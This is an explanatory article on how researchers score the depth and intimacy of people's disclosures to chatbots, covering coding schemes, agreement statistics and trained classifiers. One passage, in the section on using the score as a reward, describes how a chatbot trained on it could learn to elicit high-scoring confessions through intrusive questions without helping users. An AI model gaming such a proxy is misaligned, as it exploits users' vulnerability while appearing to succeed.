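# Measuring Disclosure Depth and Intimacy in Chatbot Conversations as a Training or Evaluation Signal

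## What it means to score a disclosure

Self-disclosure is telling another party facts, thoughts or feelings about oneself. Psychologists have long studied it as part of how people become close. People also disclose things to chatbots, and researchers and developers now rate the depth of those disclosures with a number, called a disclosure score. A human coder can assign the score by following written rules (a coding scheme), or a trained classifier can compute it. Most often now, a large language model assigns it using a rubric. A model in that role is called an LLM judge.

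People can disclose personal information even to a partner that isn't sociable. In *Personally speaking*, Ferland, Qu and Koutstaal (2026) had 33 people plan their days with a voice assistant that a hidden researcher operated. The assistant kept small talk to a minimum and never revealed anything about itself. Across 114 sessions, they still marked 256 candidate disclosures, and 28 of the 33 participants made at least one.

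*The Channel Matters* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) defines disclosure as verbally revealing any information about oneself to another person, while Greene and Magsamen Conrad (2010) limit the term to deliberately sharing private information. The wider definition suits scoring better because the scale can then separate trivial disclosures from private ones.

Most of this literature describes disclosure along two dimensions. Breadth is the range of topics a person talks about, and depth is how private, personally significant or vulnerable a disclosure is. Both come from social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published in 1973. They pictured the self as an onion. Macmillan's *The Relational Self*, a textbook chapter, puts birthplace and age on the outside, opinions about music or politics further in, and values, fears and self-concept at the centre.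 As a relationship develops, talk moves from the outer topics towards the central ones. First Look's *Social Penetration Theory*, a teaching outline, makes the stronger claim that closeness develops only if people make that move gradually and in order. Disclosure scores don't need this claim, because they use only the ordering of topics, which would be just as usable if people regularly told their worst fears to strangers.

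Suppose one person sends a chatbot these four messages:

1. "The bus was late again."
2. "I prefer working nights."
3. "I turned down the promotion because I don't trust myself with people under me."
4. "I haven't told anyone, but I cry in the car before every shift."

Most people would probably rank them in this order. The bus message contains almost nothing about the speaker, and the nights message gives a preference. The promotion and car messages are both deep, but it is less obvious which is deeper. A coder who thinks of depth as emotional exposure will pick the car message, while one who takes the onion literally could pick the promotion message, because a judgement about one's own character is very close to self-concept.

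### Depth, sensitivity, wording and closeness

Papers in this area use "depth", "intimacy" and "sensitivity" loosely, for at least four different properties. The ranking above is meant to measure one of them, depth of content.

Sensitivity is how much harm could follow if the information reached the wrong party. It often rises with depth, but not always. If the writer of the nights message adds her full name and the hospital ward where she works, the message gets no deeper, but a stalker could now find her. In *What to Say When Seeking Support Online*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2020) wrote forum posts asking for support, added either peripheral details (location, major, occupation) or core ones (values, beliefs, fears), and had 703 undergraduates reply. Readers rated the posters as less anonymous when the details were peripheral, even though those details are shallower.

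In their pre-test, 113 students rated the posts on an 11-point scale of perceived privacy. Core posts had a mean of 5.25 and peripheral posts 4.04, with standard deviations of about 3. The order matches the theory, but the gap is small for posts meant to represent the innermost and outermost layers of the onion model.

Raters perceive intimacy of wording in the language itself. "Daily pre-shift crying, undisclosed to date" carries much the same facts as the car message but sounds like a form. Software that counts words can pick up some of this difference, though not reliably. Ferland and colleagues analyzed their participants' disclosures with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that scores text by the categories its words fall into. LIWC's summary measure of authenticity should be higher for more self-disclosing language, but disclosures that human raters had judged highly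 intimate averaged 89.2 out of 100, while those judged low in intimacy averaged 93.6. Almost all the disclosures scored near the top, which left little room for the measure to distinguish the two groups. The groups differed far more in positive tone, with scores of 18.5 for high intimacy and 70.8 for low intimacy. The comparison is descriptive and the high-intimacy group had only 30 disclosures, but it suggests that raters were partly mistaking unhappiness for intimacy.

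Felt closeness is a state of a person, not a property of a message, so researchers measure it by asking people. *Gender-specific interpersonal neural synchronization during same-gender closeness-building interactions among strangers* describes separate questionnaires for closeness and depth of disclosure, which participants filled in repeatedly during the conversation. The depth questionnaire also covers how much people revealed and how honest they were. Closeness and disclosure can be weakly linked. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, people felt closer to partners whose replies scored higher on a LIWC measure of self-disclosure, but the correlation was only .24, which leaves about 94% of the variation in closeness unexplained. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes mixed findings for chatbots that disclose, including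 a case in which deep, reciprocal disclosure by the chatbot failed to foster intimacy.

Rating scales often merge these properties on purpose. Ferland and colleagues define intimacy as how personal or sensitive a disclosure is. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) puts emotional exposure and other sensitive information together in its deepest level. *Getting acquainted*, a study of children talking to a robot, bases its levels of intimacy on the risk that a listener will think badly of the speaker. Merging does little harm when the properties rise and fall together. When they don't, nobody can tell from the score which one changed. This matters because a developer who wants to protect sensitive data needs to track a different property from one who wants to know whether users are opening up.

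### The user's disclosures and the chatbot's own

A scorer can rate disclosure by either the user or the assistant. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) includes a rubric for an LLM judge with the same definitions for both, from 0 (the speaker does not talk about themselves) to 3 (the speaker shares highly personal and vulnerable information). The examples for level 3 include mental health struggles and being fired.

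When a user says something like those examples, the events may have happened. A chatbot that writes "I was fired last year too" has not lost a job, but the sentence still fits level 3. A depth score for the chatbot therefore measures how it writes, while a score for the user is at least meant to measure what the person revealed. Chatbot replies can also score higher than human ones. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, AI-generated replies for deep conversations averaged 38.0 on the LIWC disclosure measure, against 32.3 for human-written replies.

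The user and the chatbot also influence each other through reciprocity, the tendency to answer a disclosure with one of similar depth. Yang and colleagues attribute it to a combination of mimicry, feeling trusted, and feeling obliged after receiving something of value. A developer can therefore try to deepen users' disclosures by making the chatbot disclose first. But this would raise the average score across all turns even if users' own disclosures got no deeper, so the two speakers' scores should be reported separately.

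### Describing, comparing, rewarding

The simplest use of a disclosure score is to describe past conversations. Yang and colleagues automatically scored messages in an online cancer support community and found more negative self-disclosure on the public boards than in private messages, the reverse of what earlier work had found on Facebook. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) sorts people's messages to companion chatbots into high, low and no self-disclosure, and pairs these labels with a questionnaire on how willing people feel to disclose. For this kind of work, a scorer can be wrong about many individual messages, and the pattern over thousands of them will still mostly hold if the errors don't systematically raise one group's scores relative to another's.

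Comparing systems requires more of the scorer, because its errors must be similar under both designs. *Alter egos alter engagement*, for example, measures whether a perspective-taking exercise changes how much people tell a chatbot and how deeply. If one design makes people write longer messages, and the scorer tends to grade long messages as deep, that design will score higher even if people have not opened up any further.

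In both of these uses the score is a metric, because it measures conversations without changing them. It may also be a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they care about. A product team that treats depth as a sign of trust or of benefit to the user is using it as a proxy, while a researcher who wants to know how deep disclosures go has little need for one.

The third use of a disclosure score is as a reward. A chatbot chooses its replies using a policy, usually a trained model, and a reward is a number that training pushes the policy to increase. When the disclosure score is the reward, the chatbot's behaviour changes in whatever way raises the score, so earlier scores affect the later conversations to be scored.

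Kwok and colleagues ran into a mild form of this without training anything. They needed simulated users whose messages had a set depth, so they had one model write each message and an LLM judge check it. If the judge's rating didn't match the intended depth, the writing model tried again with the judge's feedback, up to 12 times. Messages at the shallowest disclosure level took 1.69 attempts on average with Microsoft's Phi-4 as the judge and 5.00 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They decided against computing an agreement statistic because each judge's feedback had shaped the messages it went on to rate, so the two judges were rating different messages.

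A disclosure score needs to be more accurate when used as a reward than in its other uses, because training can make the scorer's errors more common. In a fixed set of conversations, the frequency of those errors doesn't change. A policy under training tries many replies and learns to favour those that lead to high scores. If some replies draw out high-scoring messages without helping the user, training will favour them as readily as good ones. A user might write the car message after weeks of finding the chatbot useful, or because the chatbot asked "What have you never told anyone?" in its second turn. A scorer given only the message would assign the same score in both cases. An error rate that would barely affect a description of existing conversations could therefore largely determine how a chatbot trained on the score behaves.

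### How often coders agree

Before trusting these scores, researchers usually check whether two people following the same rules give the same labels. Raw agreement is the share of messages that both people label the same way. It is easy to understand but often misleading for disclosure, because in many collections most messages disclose little or nothing.

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, work through a set of tables that show the problem. Here are the counts from one of them, recast as 100 messages that two coders have sorted:

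| | Coder B: no disclosure | Coder B: disclosure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: no disclosure | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Coder A: disclosure | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The coders agree on 85 + 5 = 90 messages, so raw agreement is .90. But each of them says "no disclosure" 90% of the time, and two people who did that at random would agree often. They would both say "no disclosure" on .9 × .9 = .81 of the messages and both say "disclosure" on .1 × .1 = .01, which makes .82 in all. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders actually fill:

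κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (.90 − .82) / (1 − .82) = .44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Another of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables has counts of 90, 5, 5 and 0. Raw agreement is again .90, but the coders never pick out the same disclosure, and kappa falls to −.05. When the two categories are about equally common, raw agreement of only .85 gives a kappa of .70.

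Statisticians call this a paradox, and some regard it as a defect. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend a different statistic, Bangdiwala's B, which is .88 for the table above. For disclosure, kappa's low value seems more useful as a warning, because coder B marked only five of the ten messages that coder A marked as disclosures, and those ten are the messages a study of disclosure is about.

A weakness of kappa is that its value depends on how common each category is. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces low values to either an outcome that really is very common or a rater who leans towards it, and kappa alone can't distinguish the two. A kappa from a companion app, where people confide a lot, is therefore not directly comparable with one from a homework helper. Publishing the full table of ratings helps. When there are several depth levels, it also helps to compute kappa for each level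 separately, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* advises.

Two relatives of Cohen's kappa come up often. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement: it is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and for the table above it comes to about .45. It copes with missing ratings, and it can weigh disagreements by their size. That matters for depth, where the levels have an order. Two coders who give the promotion message a 2 and a 3 have a smaller quarrel than two who give it a 0 and a 3, and plain kappa treats both cases alike. (Cronbach's alpha, which *The Rise of AI Companions* reports as .89 for its questionnaire, is a different thing. It measures whether the items of a questionnaire go together.)

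All of these statistics measure reliability, meaning how well raters agree with one another. Two coders who both treat every sentence containing "I" as deep would reach a kappa of 1, even if many of those sentences reveal little. Checking validity, or whether the ratings are correct, requires an outside standard, and depth has no obvious one.

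## How human coders grade depth

There is no outside standard for depth, so a study's coding scheme in effect defines it. Most schemes come from research on conversations between people, and chatbot researchers have adapted them. Some schemes grade depth by the type of disclosure, ranking feelings above opinions and opinions above facts. Others grade it by how much the disclosure exposes, so a fact, an opinion or a feeling can each be shallow or deep.

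### Separate scales for information, thoughts and feelings

Barak and Gluck-Ofri (2007), in *Degree and Reciprocity of Self-Disclosure in Online Forums*, had three judges rate each forum message three times: once for the information in it, once for the thoughts and once for the feelings. They adjusted an older rating scale from 1971, and each of their three scales has three levels:

| | 1: no disclosure | 2: little disclosure | 3: high disclosure |
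|---|---|---|---|
| Information | General or routine facts with no personal reference | General facts about the writer, such as age, occupation or hobbies | Facts that expose the writer or people close to them, such as character traits or problem behaviour |
| Thoughts | General ideas only | Personal thoughts about past events or future plans | Thoughts about one's own character, looks or health, or intimate wishes |
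| Feelings | No feelings | Mild feelings such as confusion, or ordinary worries and frustrations | Deep feelings such as humiliation, anxiety, fear or pain |

The examples show where the boundaries fall. On the thoughts scale, "I remember the day my mother died" is a 2 because it is a thought about a past event, while "I wish I had bigger breasts" is a 3 because it is an intimate wish about the writer's own body. So the scale doesn't measure how serious the subject is. On the feelings scale, frustration at getting a B in maths is a 2, and shaking with fear in an empty house is a 3.

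The judges were therapists with at least a master's degree in counselling or clinical psychology. They attended a workshop, practised on other forum messages and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. They then rated 30 more practice messages as a test, and their agreement was good for a three-level judgement, with kappas of .77 for information, .71 for thoughts and .74 for feelings. But this test came right after training. Rating the real messages took about a month, and nobody reported whether the judges continued to agree as closely.

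The real messages were 480 posts from an Israeli web portal, half of them first posts in a thread and half the first replies to those posts. Three of the six forums offered support (for cancer, adolescents in distress, and bereavement), and three were for discussion (of vegetarianism, Harry Potter, and motorcycles). In the support forums, 54.1% of first posts showed high disclosure overall and 6.7% showed none. In the discussion forums, 1.7% showed high disclosure and 83.3% showed none. This is some evidence that the scales measure what they should, but the test was not demanding, since most people could tell these two kinds of forum apart without training.

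Barak and Gluck-Ofri also looked for reciprocity by correlating the rating of each first post with that of its first reply. The correlation was .53 for feelings, .42 for thoughts, .38 for information and .49 for the total. It was much weaker for two measures that need no judge, the number of words (.20) and the number of first-person words (.21). Part of this pattern may not reflect reciprocity, because the figures pool all six forums. People in a bereavement forum tend to write revealing posts and revealing replies, while people in a motorcycle forum tend to write neither, and that difference alone would produce a positive correlation. Barak and Gluck-Ofri report a similar pattern within each type of forum, so pooling is unlikely to explain everything, but the pooled correlations are probably too high as estimates of reciprocity.

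### Descriptive and evaluative intimacy

*Intimacy and reciprocity of exchange* (Morton, 1978) uses two dimensions instead of three: descriptive intimacy, which is the disclosure of private facts, and evaluative intimacy, which is the disclosure of personal feelings or opinions. Barak and Gluck-Ofri put feelings and opinions on separate dimensions.

*Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2025) applies Morton's distinction to people talking with a language model. Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts, often through homework. For two weeks, 26 university students did such homework in their own rooms, 14 with a small robot and 12 with a chatbot. GPT-3.5 generated the guidance for both groups. Coders marked every student turn as high or low in descriptive intimacy and in evaluative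 intimacy. Between the first day and the last, the share of turns high in evaluative intimacy rose from 27% to 42% with the robot and fell from 20% to 12% with the chatbot. Descriptive intimacy did not differ significantly between the groups or over time.

The researchers trained four undergraduates as coders in four workshops over two weeks. On just over a tenth of the transcripts, average agreement was 79% for descriptive intimacy and 80% for evaluative intimacy, with kappas of .57 and .63. So two coders would disagree on roughly one turn in five, even though they had only two levels to choose from. Such disagreement usually makes differences between groups harder to detect and doesn't create them, so it is not a strong reason to doubt the result for the robot. The study's small sample and its comparison of only two days are better reasons for caution.

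### The ladder from facts to feelings

A third scheme uses a single scale meant to rank disclosure by depth. In *Dialoging Resonance*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2021) built a chatbot that discussed films and the COVID-19 pandemic before recommending a film or some self-care, and 372 people talked to it. Coders gave each user sentence one of four labels, in ascending order: none, factual, cognitive (opinions, preferences and reasoning) or emotional. Liang and colleagues equate the factual level with what social penetration theorists call peripheral disclosure, the cognitive level with intermediate disclosure and the emotional level with core disclosure.

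Their decision rules are unusually explicit. They define self-disclosure as intentional, so a minimal answer counts as factual even if the chatbot asked for an opinion. Answering "yes" to a yes/no question is factual, and so is picking one of two options without giving a reason. Volunteering a reason makes the answer cognitive. A sentence is emotional if it reveals a feeling or contains an exclamation mark, an interjection, an emoji or emphatic capitals. Two of the researchers labelled 76 sentences separately and reached a kappa of .711. After they discussed their differences, one of them labelled another 535 alone.

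Equating "core" with "emotional" departs from the onion model, which puts values and self-concept at the centre along with fears. Other researchers, including Pan and colleagues, follow the model more closely. *What You Say Is What You Get*, an experiment with baseline, peripheral and core versions of support-seeking posts, links disclosure of self-concept to more involved replies, in which the repliers also disclosed more about themselves. In such experiments, the researchers decide the depth when they write the posts, so nobody has to grade them afterwards. But studies differ in what they count as a core disclosure, which can be a belief about oneself in one study and a sad emoji in another.

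### The same messages under two schemes

The table below applies the definitions published by Barak and Gluck-Ofri and by Liang and colleagues to the four messages from the previous section. The fifth message comes from a codebook for tweets about mental health in *X-pressing Intimacy* (Pal, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The scores are illustrative, and a trained coder could reasonably score some messages one level higher or lower.

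| Message | Information | Thoughts | Feelings | Sum (3–9) | Label on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bus was late again." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | None |
| "I prefer working nights." | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Cognitive |
| "I turned down the promotion because I don't trust myself with people under me." | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | Cognitive |
| "I haven't told anyone, but I cry in the car before every shift." | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | Emotional |
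| "I attempted suicide when I was younger." | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Factual |

The two schemes rank different messages highest. The promotion message has the highest sum because it contains an exposing fact, a judgement about the writer's own character and a worry. On the ladder, it gets the same label as a preference for night shifts, and the car message ranks above both. More training for the coders would not remove this disagreement, because each result follows from that scheme's rules.

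The fifth message's score is harder to defend in either scheme. A person who discloses a suicide attempt in a flat sentence gets the same sum as a person who prefers nights, and ranks lower on the ladder. A generous coder might give the message a 2 for thoughts, by analogy with the memory of a mother's death, but that would add only one point. The three separate ratings are more informative than their sum, because the 3 for information shows that the writer exposed something. Morton's scheme would also identify the message as a disclosure high in descriptive intimacy and low in evaluative intimacy.

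Pal and colleagues grade depth on three levels. They reserve the highest mostly for certain topics, including suicidal thoughts and attempts, self-harm, psychosis and experiences of stigma. Describing how a condition affects daily life is moderate, as in "I take medication for my anxiety every morning." A bare diagnosis is low, as in "I have depression and I love playing video games." Two annotators reached a kappa of .73, and a third researcher resolved their disagreements.

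The body of the same paper defines the levels differently. High intimacy means a detailed account of private experiences, and a reference to suicide does not determine the level by itself. By that definition, the fifth message would belong near the bottom because it has no detail. The difference matters for the tweets because the researchers collected some of them by searching for phrases such as "I tried to kill myself", and a short tweet may contain little else.

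Amount of detail is thus a third possible meaning of depth, besides the kind of disclosure and how much it exposes. *Remini* (2025), a study of a chatbot that helped 24 pairs of friends, relatives and partners reminisce together, adapts the three scales from 2007 but grades them largely by detail. Its example of the highest level for information is a description of a lake in Hakone, with a strong wind, the smell of sea salt and rocky trails. The description exposes little about the speaker and ends with a mild statement of happiness. Detail may well be the right thing to measure in a study of memory. *Remini* and the forum studies both score information, thoughts and feelings from 1 to 3, but their scores are not comparable, because level 1 in *Remini* covers both surface disclosure and no disclosure at all.

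### What coders read at once

Every coding scheme needs a unit, the stretch of text that gets one rating. Liang and colleagues coded sentences, Kian and colleagues coded turns, and Barak and Gluck-Ofri coded whole messages, which averaged 154 words in the support forums. *Remini* rates an entire phase of a conversation at once. So does *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), in which 36 couples answered personal questions in a group chat with a chatbot.

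The choice can change the result even if people write the same words. Suppose a nurse types the bus message, the nights message and the car message. If she sends them as one turn, a coder will probably mark it as high, making the share of high turns 1. If she sends them separately, the share is one third. A chatbot that waits for long answers could therefore look better at eliciting depth than one that interrupts with short questions. Kian and colleagues score a session by its share of high turns, so their measure has this weakness.

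Longer units have the opposite problem, because a coder has more text in which to find something deep. Liang and colleagues give each turn the label of its deepest sentence. Using a classifier trained on the coders' labels, they found that users tended to reply more deeply to deeper disclosures by the chatbot. The replies were also longer, averaging 6.7 words after a factual disclosure and 8.9 after an emotional one in the film conversations, and 9.7 and 12.4 in the pandemic conversations. A longer reply is more likely to contain an emotional sentence or an exclamation mark, so length might explain some of the apparent reciprocity, although differences of two or three words probably can't explain all of it.

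In *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, couples disclosed more deeply on all three scales when the chatbot gave them warmth and encouragement than when it only asked the questions. The researchers sensibly compared only the question phases that all couples had gone through, but the encouraged couples seem to have spent longer on those questions. Because each rating covers a whole phase, it is hard to tell whether they opened up more per minute or simply talked for longer.

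### How much context coders see

The forum judges saw each message on a separate page, in random order and without names. Barak and Gluck-Ofri also removed nicknames, because a name like "TheDepressed" could influence a rating. Hiding the connection between posts and replies was sensible because a judge who has just read a harrowing post may well see more depth in the reply, and the ratings would then show reciprocity created by the judge.

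In a chat, however, a message can be unintelligible on its own. "Yes" discloses nothing by itself, but as an answer to "Have you ever told your husband?" it may be the most private thing in the conversation. Liang and colleagues let their coders consider the chatbot's previous turn, which affects how they code a message. "I prefer working nights" is coded as cognitive if the user volunteers it, but as factual if the chatbot asked "Do you prefer days or nights?"

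This use of context makes the label partly a measure of initiative. A user who answers a very intrusive question in one word gets a factual label, however much that word reveals. The label is therefore useful for studying how willing people are to open up, but it would mislead researchers who want to know what people have revealed. A coder who sees only the answer, without the question, will miss the disclosure altogether. Pal and colleagues also use context to separate real disclosures from jokes. In their codebook, the lowest level includes a tweet whose writer says an actor is so attractive that they want to die.

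Agreement also depends on the rules on context and on how researchers measure it. *A Robot That Listens* (2025) applies the 2007 scales to answers that people gave a robot, and its two human annotators reached kappas of .629, .912 and .838 on 54 responses. *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), another robot study, reports a kappa of .900 for three levels of disclosure, measured after its two raters had discussed their disagreements and refined the labels. Agreement measured after such a discussion partly reflects how well the raters settled their differences, so it is a poor guide to whether a third person would give the same labels from the written rules alone.

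### From several ratings to one number

Researchers who rate several dimensions often want a single score. Barak and Gluck-Ofri add their three scales together, but they don't discuss how the sum favours messages that disclose a bit of everything. A message that says only "I'm shaking with fear" may get a 3 for feelings and little else, while a calm paragraph with some biography, some plans and a mild frustration scores 2 on every scale and gets a higher total. Of the 120 first posts in discussion forums, 51 disclosed at least some information about the writer, but only 20 counted as disclosing anything overall, so at least 31 posts revealed something on one scale and still ended up in the overall category of no disclosure.

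Other ways of combining ratings rank messages differently. Kwok and colleagues count how many dimensions are high, which would at least put the suicide attempt above the preference for nights. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, a message needs only to be personal, sensitive or emotionally vulnerable to reach the top level. The rubric in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* labels its levels peripheral, personal and core but gives no rule for weighing topic against emotion, so the coder or model has to decide.

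A single depth score can also combine several different things. Klos and Loomis (1978), in *A Rating Scale of Intimate Disclosure between Late Adolescents and Their Friends*, asked 128 college students to reconstruct intimate conversations with their closest friends. The ratings were based on the topic, the feeling in the disclosure, its spontaneity and how receptive the friend was. Because the scale counts the listener's receptiveness, it would give higher scores to users of a more welcoming chatbot even if they had said the same things as other users. A researcher could then mistake the chatbot's manner for an effect on its users.

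### Whether levels can be averaged

Depth levels are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced. The step from saying nothing about oneself to mentioning a job may be much smaller than the step from mentioning a job to describing a breakdown. Averaging the levels treats the two steps as equal.

Suppose a coder rates one user's three messages 2, 2 and 2, and another user's 1, 1 and 3. The averages are 2 and 1.67, so the first user seems to disclose more deeply. But the numbers only record the order of the levels, so the levels could just as well be labeled 1, 2 and 5. The averages would then be 2 and 2.33, and the second user would seem to disclose more deeply. The correct comparison depends on how much deeper level 3 is than level 2, which the ratings don't measure.

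The spacing between levels doesn't matter when one group has a larger share of messages both at level 2 or above and at level 3, because its average is then higher under any numeric labels that keep the order. The support forums had far larger shares of first posts both at low disclosure or above and at high disclosure, so they easily meet this condition. Barak and Gluck-Ofri also averaged the three judges' ratings of each message before adding the scales, which again assumes even spacing, but a gap this large would appear under almost any other method.

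Smaller differences need more careful analysis, and several of the chatbot and robot studies provide it. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* compares its conditions with tests that use only the rank order of the ratings. *From Small Talk to Rapport* treats the level of each turn as an ordered category. Pal and colleagues report the share of posts at each level, which is the easiest approach for a reader to check. Reporting only the share of high-level turns also avoids any assumption about the spacing between levels, but it loses the difference between disclosing nothing and disclosing a little.

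### Are feelings deeper than facts?

The ladder depends on the assumption that feelings are deeper than opinions, and opinions deeper than facts. This is reasonable because other people can often learn the facts of someone's life from elsewhere, but they mostly learn how that person feels about them by being told. Kian and colleagues add that trust and connection in therapy grow mainly out of emotions, values and personal judgements, since these let a client feel understood. Feelings were also the rarest kind of disclosure in the discussion forums, where people had no special reason to confide. There, 89.2% of first posts contained no feelings about the writer's own life, and 57.5% contained no personal information.

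Rarity is weak evidence of depth, though, because people discussing motorcycles have more use for facts than for feelings. The robot study doesn't settle the question either. Evaluative intimacy changed over the two weeks and descriptive intimacy didn't, but the exercises asked students to examine their thoughts and ways of coping, which left more room for evaluative intimacy to change. Even if talking to a robot does affect one kind of disclosure more, that kind isn't necessarily deeper.

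Morton provides the most direct evidence against the assumption that feelings are the deepest level of disclosure. She compared 24 married couples with 24 male-female pairs of strangers as they discussed topics chosen from lists of intimate and non-intimate ones. If depth increases as people become close, and feelings are the deepest level, the spouses should have disclosed far more feelings than the strangers. They disclosed more private facts, but not more personal feelings or opinions. Strangers also tended to trivialize the intimate topics, which may explain how they could express opinions and feelings freely without revealing much. The study used one laboratory task with 48 pairs, and spouses may not bother to state feelings that their partner already knows.

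Liang and colleagues give a reply beginning "Yes, I totally support online shopping!" as an example of emotional disclosure. It counts as emotional because of its enthusiasm, so it ranks above any fact a user could state calmly, including a bereavement or a prison sentence. The exclamation-mark rule makes this case extreme, but removing the rule would not fix the problem. "I'm annoyed that the shop was closed" sincerely reports a feeling, so it would still rank above a calm mention of a suicide attempt.

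Feelings may be deeper than facts on average, at least when both concern the same event. "I cried for a month after the divorce" is probably deeper than "I got divorced." But depth varies so much among both facts and feelings that knowing which one a message contains is a poor guide to its depth. Barak and Gluck-Ofri graded facts and feelings separately before adding up the scores, which lets coders give a trivial feeling a low score and a grave fact a high one. On a single scale that ranks feelings above facts, a user who reports a catastrophe without expressing emotion scores lower than one who is pleased about a film.

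## Models trained to rate the intimacy of text

Human coding is too slow for large collections of text. The three therapists in Barak and Gluck-Ofri's study needed about a month to rate 480 forum posts, and some researchers wanted to rate millions of messages. In the 2010s, these researchers began training models to imitate human coders. People label a small sample, the model learns which features of the text go with which labels, and then it rates the rest.

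LLM judges have largely replaced these models, partly because a developer can change a judge's definition of depth by rewriting its prompt, while a trained model needs new labels. But the judges often use the same levels and definitions as the older models. The older models are also easier to analyze, so they show how a scorer can look accurate while using very little of a message's content.

### Pronouns and secrets

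Bak, Lin and Oh (2014), in *Self-disclosure topic model for classifying and analyzing Twitter conversations*, set out to rate 17 million tweets from conversations between pairs of users. They merged Barak and Gluck-Ofri's three scales into one scale with three levels: general (nothing about the writer or anyone close to them), medium (ordinary personal information) and high (something sensitive that people usually keep secret).

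The model builds on latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that finds topics by looking for words that tend to occur in the same texts. Left alone, the method would find topics such as food and football, which have no particular connection to disclosure. Bak and colleagues connected topics to levels in two steps:

1. A classifier looks for "I", "my" and "me" and uses them to estimate whether the tweet is general or personal.
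2. If the tweet is personal, its other words decide between medium and high. Some words and phrases, called seeds, start out strongly tied to one level.

Seeds for the medium level include "My name is" and "I live in". For the high level, Bak and colleagues collected 26,523 anonymous posts from the website Six Billion Secrets and picked words much more typical of those posts than of random tweets, such as "acne", "bulimia" and "addicted". At each level, that level's seeds start with a weight of 2, seeds for other levels start with 0.000001, and ordinary words start with 0.01. The model then learns from unlabelled tweets which other words tend to appear alongside the seeds.

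First-person pronouns carry much of the signal because it is hard to talk about oneself without them. When Bak and colleagues looked for the words and phrases that best separated general tweets from personal ones, 18 of the top 30 contained a first-person pronoun. A classifier that used only pronouns labelled 63.2% of test conversations correctly, and the full model managed 64.5%. (Calling every conversation medium would have been right about 49% of the time.)

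The seeds helped mainly at the high level, where the pronoun classifier had an F1 score of .10 and the full model .43. F1 combines the share of real cases a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are real, and a perfect score is 1. Only 32 of the 301 labelled conversations were at that level, so the .43 comes from few examples, but the gap is large.

Counting pronouns ranks the four messages from the first section sensibly, with none of the three words in the bus message, one in the nights message, two in the car message and three in the promotion message. But "I think I left my keys at my mum's" contains four and reveals little. In *Discourse Behavior of Older Adults Interacting With a Dialogue Agent* (2019), people used the most first-person pronouns in the greeting session and when they talked about themselves and their families, although greetings are rarely deep. Pronouns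 indicate that a message is about the speaker, which is necessary for disclosure, but they are a poor measure of how deep the disclosure is.

A detector that requires more than a pronoun is stricter, but it may not measure depth any better. The detector in *Privacy in Crisis* (2020) looks for a first-person subject, a verb that fits a category of information, and a named entity such as a place. "I live in Leeds" meets all three conditions, but "I'm terrified" doesn't, because a feeling is not a named entity. The detector is therefore better suited to identifying sensitive information than to measuring depth.

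Seed words can introduce errors. When Bak and colleagues ran their model on the full collection, one of the prominent high-level topics had "sick", "throat", "cold" and "cough" among its leading words, and another consisted largely of insults and swearing. The illness topic probably arose because the seeds included "illness" and "doctor", which also appear in tweets about sore throats. Bak and colleagues then used the labels to compare pairs of users, and found that pairs who disclosed more at the start had conversations that lengthened more over time. This doesn't show that disclosure makes conversations longer, because two people who are becoming friends would probably disclose more and also talk longer. Researchers later used the topic model to re-rank a chatbot's candidate replies.

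### Best-worst scaling

A rating from 1 to 3 assumes that every rater means the same thing by a 2. Pei and Jurgens (2020), in *Quantifying Intimacy in Language*, asked for comparisons instead. They studied questions, mostly from Reddit, using a method called best-worst scaling, in which a rater sees four items at a time and picks the two extremes. Suppose the four questions are:

- A: "What do you regret most about your marriage?"
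- B: "Do you get on with your father?"
- C: "Do you enjoy your job?"
- D: "How do I get limescale out of a kettle?"

A rater picks A as the most intimate and D as the least. These two choices settle five of the six pairs: A ranks above B, C and D, and both B and C rank above D. The order of B and C remains unknown. Another set might contain B and C along with two blander questions, and if a rater picks B as the most intimate there, B ranks above C. Each question appeared in at least 12 sets, so other sets gradually settle the pairs that one set leaves unordered.

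An algorithm then turns the comparisons into scores. It gives each question a positive weight *w*, and assumes that the chance of one question ranking above another depends on their two weights:

P(B above C) = *w*<sub>B</sub> / (*w*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>C</sub>)

If raters put B above C three times out of four, B's weight should be three times C's, since 3 / (3 + 1) = .75. If they put C above D nine times out of ten, C's weight should be nine times D's. B's weight is then 27 times D's, and B should rank above D 27 times out of 28, even if no rater has seen the two together. Real comparisons are never this consistent, so the algorithm estimates the weights that best fit all of them. Pei and Jurgens express the result on a scale from −1 for the least intimate to 1 for the most intimate. The scores are relative to the collection, so a 0 doesn't mean a question lacks intimacy.

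Pei and Jurgens scored 2,397 questions this way. Two annotators labelled the same 212 sets and reached a moderate Krippendorff's alpha of .548. Pei and Jurgens argue that alpha is too harsh here, because a rater who sees four equally bland questions has to choose at random, which lowers agreement but has little effect on the scores. They prefer a split-half test, in which they randomly divided all the sets into two halves and scored the questions separately in each. The scores from the two halves had a correlation of .776.

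The argument about bland sets is reasonable, but the split-half result of .776 shows only that Pei and Jurgens's combined judgement was stable. They were the two annotators, and each half contained judgements by both of them. The test doesn't show that other people would order the questions the same way.

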